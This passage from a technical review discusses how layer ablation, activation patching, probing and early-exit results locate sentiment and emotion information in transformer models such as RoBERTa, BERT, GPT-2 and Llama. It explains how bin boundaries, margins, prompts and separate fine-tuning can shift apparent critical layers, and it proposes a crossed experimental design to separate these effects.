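Khan and Tiwari deleted layers from Laya and trained the remaining ones to imitate the original model's outputs. With twelve layers deleted and sixteen remaining, this retraining reduced the share of decisions that differed from the original model's from 44% to 9% on the types of question the model had been trained on. With eight layers deleted, retraining increased that share from 2.5% to 5.8%, even though accuracy rose from 87.6% to 88.5%.

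Retraining only the head can have a large effect too. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) removed layers from vision encoders and trained a new linear head for each of 12 image datasets. With the new heads, the encoders appeared considerably more robust to layer removal than without adaptation, and some shortened models beat the full ones. A new head can use class information that the old head could not use, so its accuracy, like a probe's, shows what the last remaining state contains.

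### Spans in decoder models

Tak and colleagues compared spans of one, three and five consecutive layers in Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer decoder. For 200 pairs of texts with different emotions, they copied the attention outputs at the last token from one text's run into the other's across each span. Longer spans transferred the emotion more successfully, and transfer peaked at layer 10 for all three lengths.

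The effect probably grows because a longer span brings in more evidence for the new emotion and stops more layers from collecting evidence for the original one. The stable peak is good evidence that layer 10 matters, particularly because zeroing the attention output of that layer alone also clearly reduced accuracy. A five-layer span by itself would be less convincing because, if only layer 10 mattered, every span centred on layers 8 to 12 would still include it, and one important layer would look like a broad region.

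In a decoder, patching the last token's whole hidden state at several consecutive layers has the same effect as patching it only at the highest of them. No other token can attend to the last one, so each overwrite replaces the result of the one before. Patching layers 8 to 12, for example, is equivalent to patching layer 12. Tak and colleagues plot each span at its centre, so a rise at layer 10 with five-layer spans would correspond to a rise at layer 12 when layers are patched one at a time. In an encoder, other tokens can attend to the classification token between overwrites, so patching a span isn't equivalent to patching its highest layer.

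Tak and colleagues also note that the transfer was harder to achieve in larger models and required longer spans of layers. Their main experiments used five layers for all ten models, which is 31% of the depth of a 16-layer model but only 12.5% of a 40-layer one. This difference alone could explain a weaker effect in the deeper model.

When patching single layers has little effect, researchers often patch several neighbouring layers together, as *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) did. It kept the windows small because larger ones might inflate the apparent localisation. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* had measured such inflation in GPT-2 XL, where patching neighbouring feed-forward blocks together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their individual effects, and turned a fairly weak peak at layer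 15 into a pronounced one.

The effect of ablating several layers together is evidence that they are redundant only if it is larger than the sum of their individual effects. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocked attention from marker tokens to the names of answer options and measured how often the model still followed a name after a swap. The largest single-layer effect was 41.2 points, in layer 16, which was smaller than the effect of blocking a four-layer window. The paper concludes that several layers read the name redundantly, but four independent layers would also have a larger effect together than any one of them.

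*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) is more cautious about its windows of two and four layers, treating a larger effect as accumulated recovery rather than as evidence that every layer in the window performs the same operation.

### Early, middle and late bins

Many summaries divide a model into early, middle and late layers. Where the boundaries are placed can hide a peak or create one, even when the measurements are identical.

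Suppose skipping layer 4 or layer 5 of a 12-layer encoder costs 6 points of accuracy, and skipping any other single layer costs nothing. The average drop per layer in each bin then depends on where the bins begin and end:

| Bins | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 1–4, 5–8, 9–12 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Layers 1–3, 4–6, 7–12 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The damage is spread evenly over the first two-thirds of the model with the first set of boundaries, but is entirely in the middle with the second.

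When all the layers in a bin are skipped together, the result also depends on where the bin boundaries fall. If layers 8 and 9 can each compensate for the loss of the other, a boundary between them leaves one in place during every test, and skipping either the middle or the late bin does no damage. Moving the boundary by one layer puts both in the same bin, and skipping that bin causes a large drop in performance.

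One unusual layer can also determine the result for its whole bin. In Laya, deleting the first four layers changed 72.8% of decisions, deleting the middle four changed 38.0% and deleting the top four changed 0.4%. Deleting the first layer alone changed 70.3%, while deleting the second, third or fourth alone changed far fewer, so the binned results make the decline in importance with depth look steadier than it is.

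If the late bin includes layer 12, overwriting the classification token with a constant throughout that bin always destroys the prediction. An experimenter who compares bins this way will therefore always find that the late layers matter most.

Skipping every possible span avoids having to choose boundaries. A 12-layer encoder has only 78 spans, including the single layers, and Phang and colleagues tested all of them. Spans still can't isolate two distant layers that can replace each other, because a span that includes layers 3 and 9, for example, also removes the five layers between them. Skipping each of the 66 possible pairs would reveal such a pair but would still miss three layers that can all replace each other.

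## Why different datasets point to different layers

The layers that look important also depend on the dataset. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, for example, RoBERTa still performed well with more consecutive middle layers removed on SST-2 than on the inference task MNLI. The important layers can also differ between two sentiment datasets. The cause is hard to identify because SST-2 and IMDB differ in wording, length and typical margin, and researchers usually fine-tune a separate model on each.

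### Plain sentiment words and sentiment in context

In "a charming film", the word "charming" nearly determines the label, and the classification token can read it in layer 1. In "far from charming", the neighbouring words reverse the meaning. Layer 1 has to add those words to the hidden state of "charming" first, so the classification token can read the result in layer 2 at the earliest. Contrast and sarcasm may require even later layers because they depend on distant parts of the text. Ablation would therefore locate sentiment in earlier layers for a dataset of plainly worded reviews than for one full of irony.

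Some evidence comes from early-exit classifiers, which have a classification head at several layers and stop at the first head that meets a criterion such as a confidence threshold. *ConsistentEE* (2023) gives four SST-2 sentences as examples for BERT-base. Two exited at layer 2, including "it's a charming and often affecting journey". Two exited only at layer 12, including one that praises a film's satire but complains about its uneven tone. But the early sentences have 7 and 9 words and the late ones have 30 and 34, so length could explain the difference as well as the contrast between praise and criticism does. *Elbert* (2021) describes a similar pattern for ALBERT, in which inputs without emotional turns or negative words exit early.

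In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) tested RoBERTa-base itself. They fine-tuned it as usual, froze it and trained a head at every layer, so each head works much like a probe. On SST-2, accuracy did not improve at layers 2 to 4 or at layer 6, rose substantially at layers such as 7 and 9, and then levelled off. Exiting early saved 33% of the running time on SST-2 with no loss of accuracy, compared with 19% on MNLI. Each dataset had its own fine-tuned model and confidence threshold, so the difference may not be due to the texts alone.

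*Early Exit Is a Natural Capability in Transformer-based Models* (2024) reports that on some tasks nearly all inputs need less than a sixth of the layers to reach the full model's answer. Its speed-up figures assume an ideal rule for when to stop. If that rule stops at the first layer whose prediction matches the final answer, random guesses between two labels at each layer would produce a match by layer 2 in 75% of cases. The result is therefore weak evidence of where a model forms its answer.

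A better test keeps the sentiment word and changes only the context. *Emo-H2A* (2026), a study that drives a robot's face from a language model's hidden states, built 200 such cases for the decoder Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each case places the same positive quotation after an unfavourable situation, which makes it sarcastic, and after a favourable one, which makes it sincere. The positivity read from the hidden state of the quotation's main positive word averaged 0.22 lower in the sarcastic version. The word's identity can't explain this drop, but the negative tone of the preceding sentence might, even if the state doesn't encode the sarcasm.

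These pairs could also show at which layers context affects the word's state. An experimenter would copy that state from the sincere version into the sarcastic one, one layer at a time. If the word is at the same position in both versions, copying at layer 0 changes nothing, so any effect of copying at a later layer must come from context incorporated into the word's state.

### Lexical and contextual layers in GPT-2

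Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, reported that word-level sentiment and context take effect in different layers. Hatua used the smallest GPT-2, a decoder with 12 layers numbered 0 to 11, and did not fine-tune it. A linear probe on the final layer classified sentiment with 95% accuracy on held-out texts. Hatua patched states between paired sentences and measured how much the probe's output changed.

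When Hatua patched the one sentiment word that differed between sentences, the effects were largest in layers 0 to 3 and peaked at layer 0. Patching sentiment words had a larger effect than patching other words. The effects varied little between contexts in layers 0 to 3 (0.038 on average) and much more in later layers (0.356).

A second experiment used 8,000 pairs that differed in features such as negation, intensifiers, sarcasm or the type of film under review. It tested three hypotheses about context and rejected all of them:

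| Hypothesis | Prediction | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer concentration | Effects peak in layers 4 to 8 | Eight kinds of change peak at layer 11, the others in layers 0 to 2 |
| Phenomenon specificity | Each kind of change has its own layer pattern | 13 of 15 kinds have layers 9, 10 and 11 as their strongest three |
| Distributed processing | Effects spread across the layers | Layers 8 to 11 account for 46% of the total, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15% |

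These results are inconsistent. The paper describes 14 kinds of change but counts 15, apparently because it lists conditional statements under both the early and the late peaks. If several kinds peak in layers 0 to 2, layers 9 to 11 can't be the strongest three for 13 kinds, at least by the same measure. The methods section also defines distributed processing as effects that concentrate in specific layers, which is the opposite of the definition in the results. Under the methods section's definition, the data would support the hypothesis.

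Much of the early pattern follows from the choice of position. If two sentences differ in a single word, replacing that word's state before the first layer recreates the other sentence exactly, so the effect is as large as it can be. At later layers, other tokens have already read the original word. Suppose the last token collects an equal twelfth of the word's sentiment in each of 12 layers and the classifier uses only the last token. Patching then transfers these shares of the effect:

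| Position patched | Before layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 6 | After layer 9 | After layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Last token | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

Patching the sentiment word points to early layers and patching the last token points to late ones, even though every layer contributes equally. The finding about other words has a similar explanation. Before the first layer, the words shared by both sentences have identical states, so only patching the sentiment word can have an effect there.

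Hatua doesn't specify which positions the context experiment patched or which position the probe uses. If they overlap, the experiment's design could also produce the late peak. This is more likely because three of the eight categories that peak at layer 11 only replace a positive word with a negative one, such as "incredible" with "abysmal". The first experiment made the same kind of change and found a peak at layer 0, so a difference between words and context can't explain the gap between the two peaks.

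*For What Reason?* (2026) found a shift of this kind within one experiment on how language models distinguish "so" from "yet". The output changed when attention was patched at the connecting word in early-to-middle layers, or at the final token in later middle layers.

Results for negation in GPT-2 also differ. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) used the same 12-layer model in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* and traced negation mainly to attention heads in layers 4 to 6, where Hatua found no peaks. They patched the attention output at the last token before the model's answer and measured the probability of the next word. The two results may be compatible, because if layers 4 to 6 move information about the negation to the last token, patching that token's whole state would still have an effect in layers 8 to 11.

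Changing the dataset also reversed the direction of their result. They scored each pair by the log-probability of a target word after the affirmative sentence minus its log-probability after the negated one. Ablating the selected heads raised this score on their template sentences but lowered it, from 0.762 to 0.755, on a public set of 360 natural pairs. The drop is too small to be strong evidence, but it suggests that heads selected on templates may not have the same effect in ordinary text.

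### Length, repeated cues and truncation

A long review usually contains many words that point to the same label. If each sentiment word indicates the correct label 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time with 5 words, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101. Real cues aren't independent, but a simple count of these words still becomes more reliable as a text gets longer. This may be why Sun and colleagues' BERT could correctly classify 89% of IMDB reviews using features from layer 1.

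When a text repeats its sentiment cues, a probe on the classification token may succeed at an earlier layer, because counting the cues is enough. Damage from erasing that token may appear at a later layer, however, because the remaining layers can gather the evidence again from many places. A long review can also contain more praise and criticism to weigh against each other, which would delay both the probe's success and the damage. In Xue and colleagues' RoBERTa, the layer 11 states separated by sentiment less clearly for long tweets than for short ones, but the two groups contained different tweets, so factors other than length may explain the difference.

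An experimenter can isolate length by shortening the same reviews to 64, 128 and 256 tokens and repeating the sweep with the same model. They can isolate repetition by keeping the length constant and masking all but one, two or four of the sentiment words. If repetition causes the late damage, the curve should rise earlier when fewer sentiment words remain.

Truncation has a separate effect because it can remove the most informative part of a review. A critic may describe the plot for 500 tokens and give a verdict in the last sentence. If that sentence is cut off, the model has to infer the verdict from scattered hints. About one IMDB review in eight is too long for RoBERTa, so truncation probably has a modest effect on an average curve. Running the sweep only on reviews that fit within 512 tokens would remove that effect.

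Some studies shorten the reviews much further. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) lists a maximum length of 132 for its preprocessed IMDB reviews, although full reviews average 292 tokens. Its IMDB results therefore describe texts much shorter than typical IMDB reviews.

### Margins and the replacement vector

Two datasets can give different critical layers even if the model processes them identically. In the earlier additive example, erasing the classification token after layer 8 leaves 61% of the margin, after layer 9 leaves 48% and after layer 10 leaves 26%. Suppose these shares hold for two datasets with average margins of 8 and 4, both with a standard deviation of 2:

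| Erased after layer | Accuracy lost, average margin 8 | Accuracy lost, average margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.2 points | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 0.7 points | 8.9 points |
| 9 | 2.8 points | 14.6 points |
| 10 | 14.8 points | 27.8 points |

If the critical layer is defined as the first where ablation lowers accuracy by five points, it is layer 10 for one dataset and layer 8 for the other. But plotting the share of the margin lost at each layer gives the same curve for both. Comparing only texts with similar margins before ablation would be a further check.

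The replacement vector can shift the curve too. If a share π of the reference texts is positive, the mean state is

r = π μ₊ + (1 − π) μ₋

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the average states of positive and negative texts. With 80% positive texts, r lies 60% of the way from the neutral midpoint to the average positive state. Replacing the classification token with it after layer 12 would probably label every review positive. On a balanced test set, accuracy would fall from 94% to 50%, but on a test set that is also 80% positive, it would fall only to 80%. The same ablation would seem to do a third as much damage. Giving the two class averages equal weight avoids the problem.

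Khan and colleagues found that removing the whole emotion component lowered the two Qwen models' accuracy by more than 9 points on tweets, but by only 1.50 and 4.17 points on SST-2. This may be partly because the component overlapped less with the sentiment direction for SST-2 than with the one for tweets.

But samples from the same dataset can differ in difficulty. With the same prompt and scoring, the larger model scored 91.00% on 600 sentences from SST-2's validation set and 81.67% on 600 from its training set. Khan and colleagues warn that, because of such differences, they can't attribute the smaller effect on SST-2 to the dataset alone.

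### Emotion labels and prompts in Llama models

Datasets also differ in how finely they divide sentiment. Separating positive from negative may take only one direction in a hidden state, but separating joy from love requires further distinctions, which could form in other layers. Two 2025 studies of Llama decoders reached different conclusions about this.

Di Palma and colleagues trained probes on three instruction-tuned Llama models. With the last token's hidden state, the probes separated positive from negative film reviews best in the middle layers, at about 90% accuracy. On tweets with six emotion labels, they did best in early layers, at about 70%. Tak and colleagues instead found that emotion information built up until the middle layers and plateaued at layer 10 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B.

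The two studies used the same model family, but almost everything else differed. Di Palma and colleagues gave the model tweets alone. Tak and colleagues used people's descriptions of events in their lives, with 13 emotion labels, and prompted the model for the emotion. They analysed only the texts the model classified correctly.

The best layer is also an unreliable measure when accuracy hardly changes with depth, because it can move from early to late with no real change in the information. In Llama 3.1 8B, Di Palma and colleagues got 96.05% on SST-2 at layer 3 and 95.99% at layer 14, both times combining the mean, maximum and minimum over all tokens. That difference is about one of the 1,821 test sentences. For emotion in the 1B model, probes at layers 1 and 10 tied at 78.8%.

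Maheswaran and Desarkar (EACL 2026) varied the texts and prompts separately in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*. They used both earlier datasets, reduced the event descriptions to six emotions and probed the last token. They tested the texts with no instruction, with a short question asking for the emotion, with a longer instruction asking for the same thing, and with a question plus two worked examples. To control for length, they gave the longer instruction almost the same number of tokens as the prompt with examples.

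These are selected accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers numbered 0 to 31. The last column gives the first layer within two points of the best accuracy in that row:

| Texts | Prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Near its best from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | None | 57% | 55% | 54% | 54% | 3 |
| Tweets | Short question | 57% | 62% | 73% | 79% | 22 |
| Tweets | Long instruction | 56% | 58% | 54% | 56% | 3 |
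| Tweets | Question and examples | 56% | 66% | 74% | 75% | 22 |
| Events | None | 65% | 70% | 73% | 72% | 9 |
| Events | Question and examples | 57% | 75% | 82% | 80% | 12 |
| Events, emotion words masked | None | 57% | 63% | 66% | 65% | 12 |
| Events, emotion words masked | Question and examples | 48% | 65% | 74% | 72% | 13 |

The tweets without a prompt reproduce the early result, and the events with examples reproduce the middle one. The disagreement depends on the prompt as well as the texts. Accuracy levels off earlier for tweets than for events without an instruction, but later for tweets when the prompt includes examples. For tweets, changing only the prompt moves the layer where accuracy levels off from 3 to 22.

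Maheswaran and Desarkar conclude that the instruction determines whether the model keeps emotion information until the last layers, because an explicit request makes that information useful for predicting the next word. This doesn't explain why the long instruction, which also asks for the emotion, gives results on tweets close to those with no instruction. Prompt length can't explain it either, since the equally long prompt with examples performed much better, so something else about the wording or format must matter.

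In this model, masking explicit emotion words lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points in these layers but shifted the depth at which accuracy levelled off by at most three layers.

RoBERTa has no prompt, but fine-tuning plays a similar role by requiring the answer in the classification token's final state. To test label granularity directly, an experimenter could fine-tune one model on two classes and another on five, using the same Yelp reviews and deriving both sets of labels from their star ratings. The comparison should use each model's accuracy above chance, because guessing gives 50% accuracy with two balanced classes and 20% with five.

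### A separate model for each dataset

Fine-tuning on different datasets produces different models, so two sweeps may disagree even if the test texts contribute nothing. Nadipalli (2025), in *Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers*, compared three BERT models fine-tuned on about 25,000 texts each:

| Training data | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 2 sentiments | 93% |
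| Reviews of the Spotify app | 5 ratings | 57% |
| News headlines | 5 topics | 93% |

Nadipalli averaged the hidden states at each layer over many texts and measured the cosine similarity between the averages before and after fine-tuning. The similarity started near 1 in all three models and fell with depth, especially after layer 10. The news model changed most. Its five labels can't fully explain this, because the Spotify model also had five but changed more gradually. However, a few very large components may dominate this similarity, as they can for word states.

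The study also trained sparse autoencoders at layers 3, 6 and 12. These small networks rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a limited number of features. In the IMDB model, features at layer 3 responded to words such as "plot" and "director", with some influence from sentiment. Features at layer 6 responded strongly to the classification token and end marker, and features at layer 12 differed sharply between positive and negative sentences. In the Spotify model, the last layer's features seemed to track the intensity of emotion.

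This sequence is plausible for sentiment, but the evidence consists of the three most variable features per autoencoder, illustrated with a few sentences. Each model and layer had its own autoencoder, so a new feature may come from a separate autoencoder training run as much as from a change in BERT. The model, texts and labels also changed together, and Nadipalli did not intervene on any feature to test whether the classifier used it.

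### Separating the model from the texts

A crossed design can separate these influences by testing every model on every dataset. Let D(a, b) be the first layer at which erasing the classification token removes half the average margin, for a model fine-tuned on dataset a and tested on dataset b. In this invented example, the usual comparison uses only the results for SST-2 on itself and IMDB on itself:

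| Fine-tuned on | Tested on SST-2 | Tested on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 10 |
| IMDB | 9 | 11 |

That comparison gives a difference of three layers, from 8 to 11. In the full table, changing the test texts accounts for two of those layers and changing the model accounts for one. If changing the texts had a different effect in each row, the model and the texts would interact, and a single number could not describe the dataset's influence.

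Bajpai and Hanawal (2024) provide a precedent for half of this design in *CEEBERT*. They noted that the confidence of intermediate heads can change in a new domain, then trained an early-exit BERT on SST-2 and ran it on IMDB and Yelp. They trained the heads at all layers together, which pushes every layer to produce an answer, so the layers where such a model exits may not match the layers where an ordinary classifier forms sentiment information.

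For RoBERTa, an experimenter could proceed as follows:

1. Fine-tune five models with different random seeds on each of SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, using the same number of training examples.
2. Test all 15 models on balanced samples of equal size from each dataset, such as 800 texts, with the same rule for truncation.
3. Sweep the classification token and the word states separately, with a replacement vector that gives every dataset and class equal weight.
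4. Repeat the comparison on subsets matched for length, such as Yelp reviews no longer than SST-2 sentences.
5. Split each test set by whether a word list alone gets the label right, and compare the two groups at similar lengths and margins.

In the last step, a program subtracts the number of negative words from the number of positive ones. "The acting is wonderful" goes into the group that the word list can classify. "The plot is thin but I loved it" has one positive and one negative word, so it scores zero and goes into the other group. If using context takes more layers, the second group's curve should be shifted toward later layers within the same model and dataset. The random seeds matter because a one-layer difference between datasets means little if two models trained on the same data differ by as much.

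### What is known for RoBERTa

No published experiment appears to have carried out this design on RoBERTa. Some of the possible causes follow from arithmetic and must affect any classifier under the right conditions, while others are still conjecture:

| Possible cause | Status for RoBERTa |
|---|---|
| Size of the margin | Demonstrated by arithmetic for accuracy curves, but nobody has measured how many layers it shifts them |
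| Sentiment in the replacement mean | Demonstrated by arithmetic for unbalanced reference texts, with an unknown effect on real curves |
| Separate fine-tuned models | Fine-tuning changes the later layers, but its share of the difference between datasets is unknown |
| Length and repeated cues | Plausible from clustering in RoBERTa and word deletion in BERT, but untested in a controlled sweep |
| Negation, contrast and sarcasm | Conjecture, supported by a few early-exit examples from related encoders |
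| Truncation | Conjecture, and probably minor when most reviews fit |
| Number of labels | Conjecture, since the Llama studies changed the texts and prompts as well |
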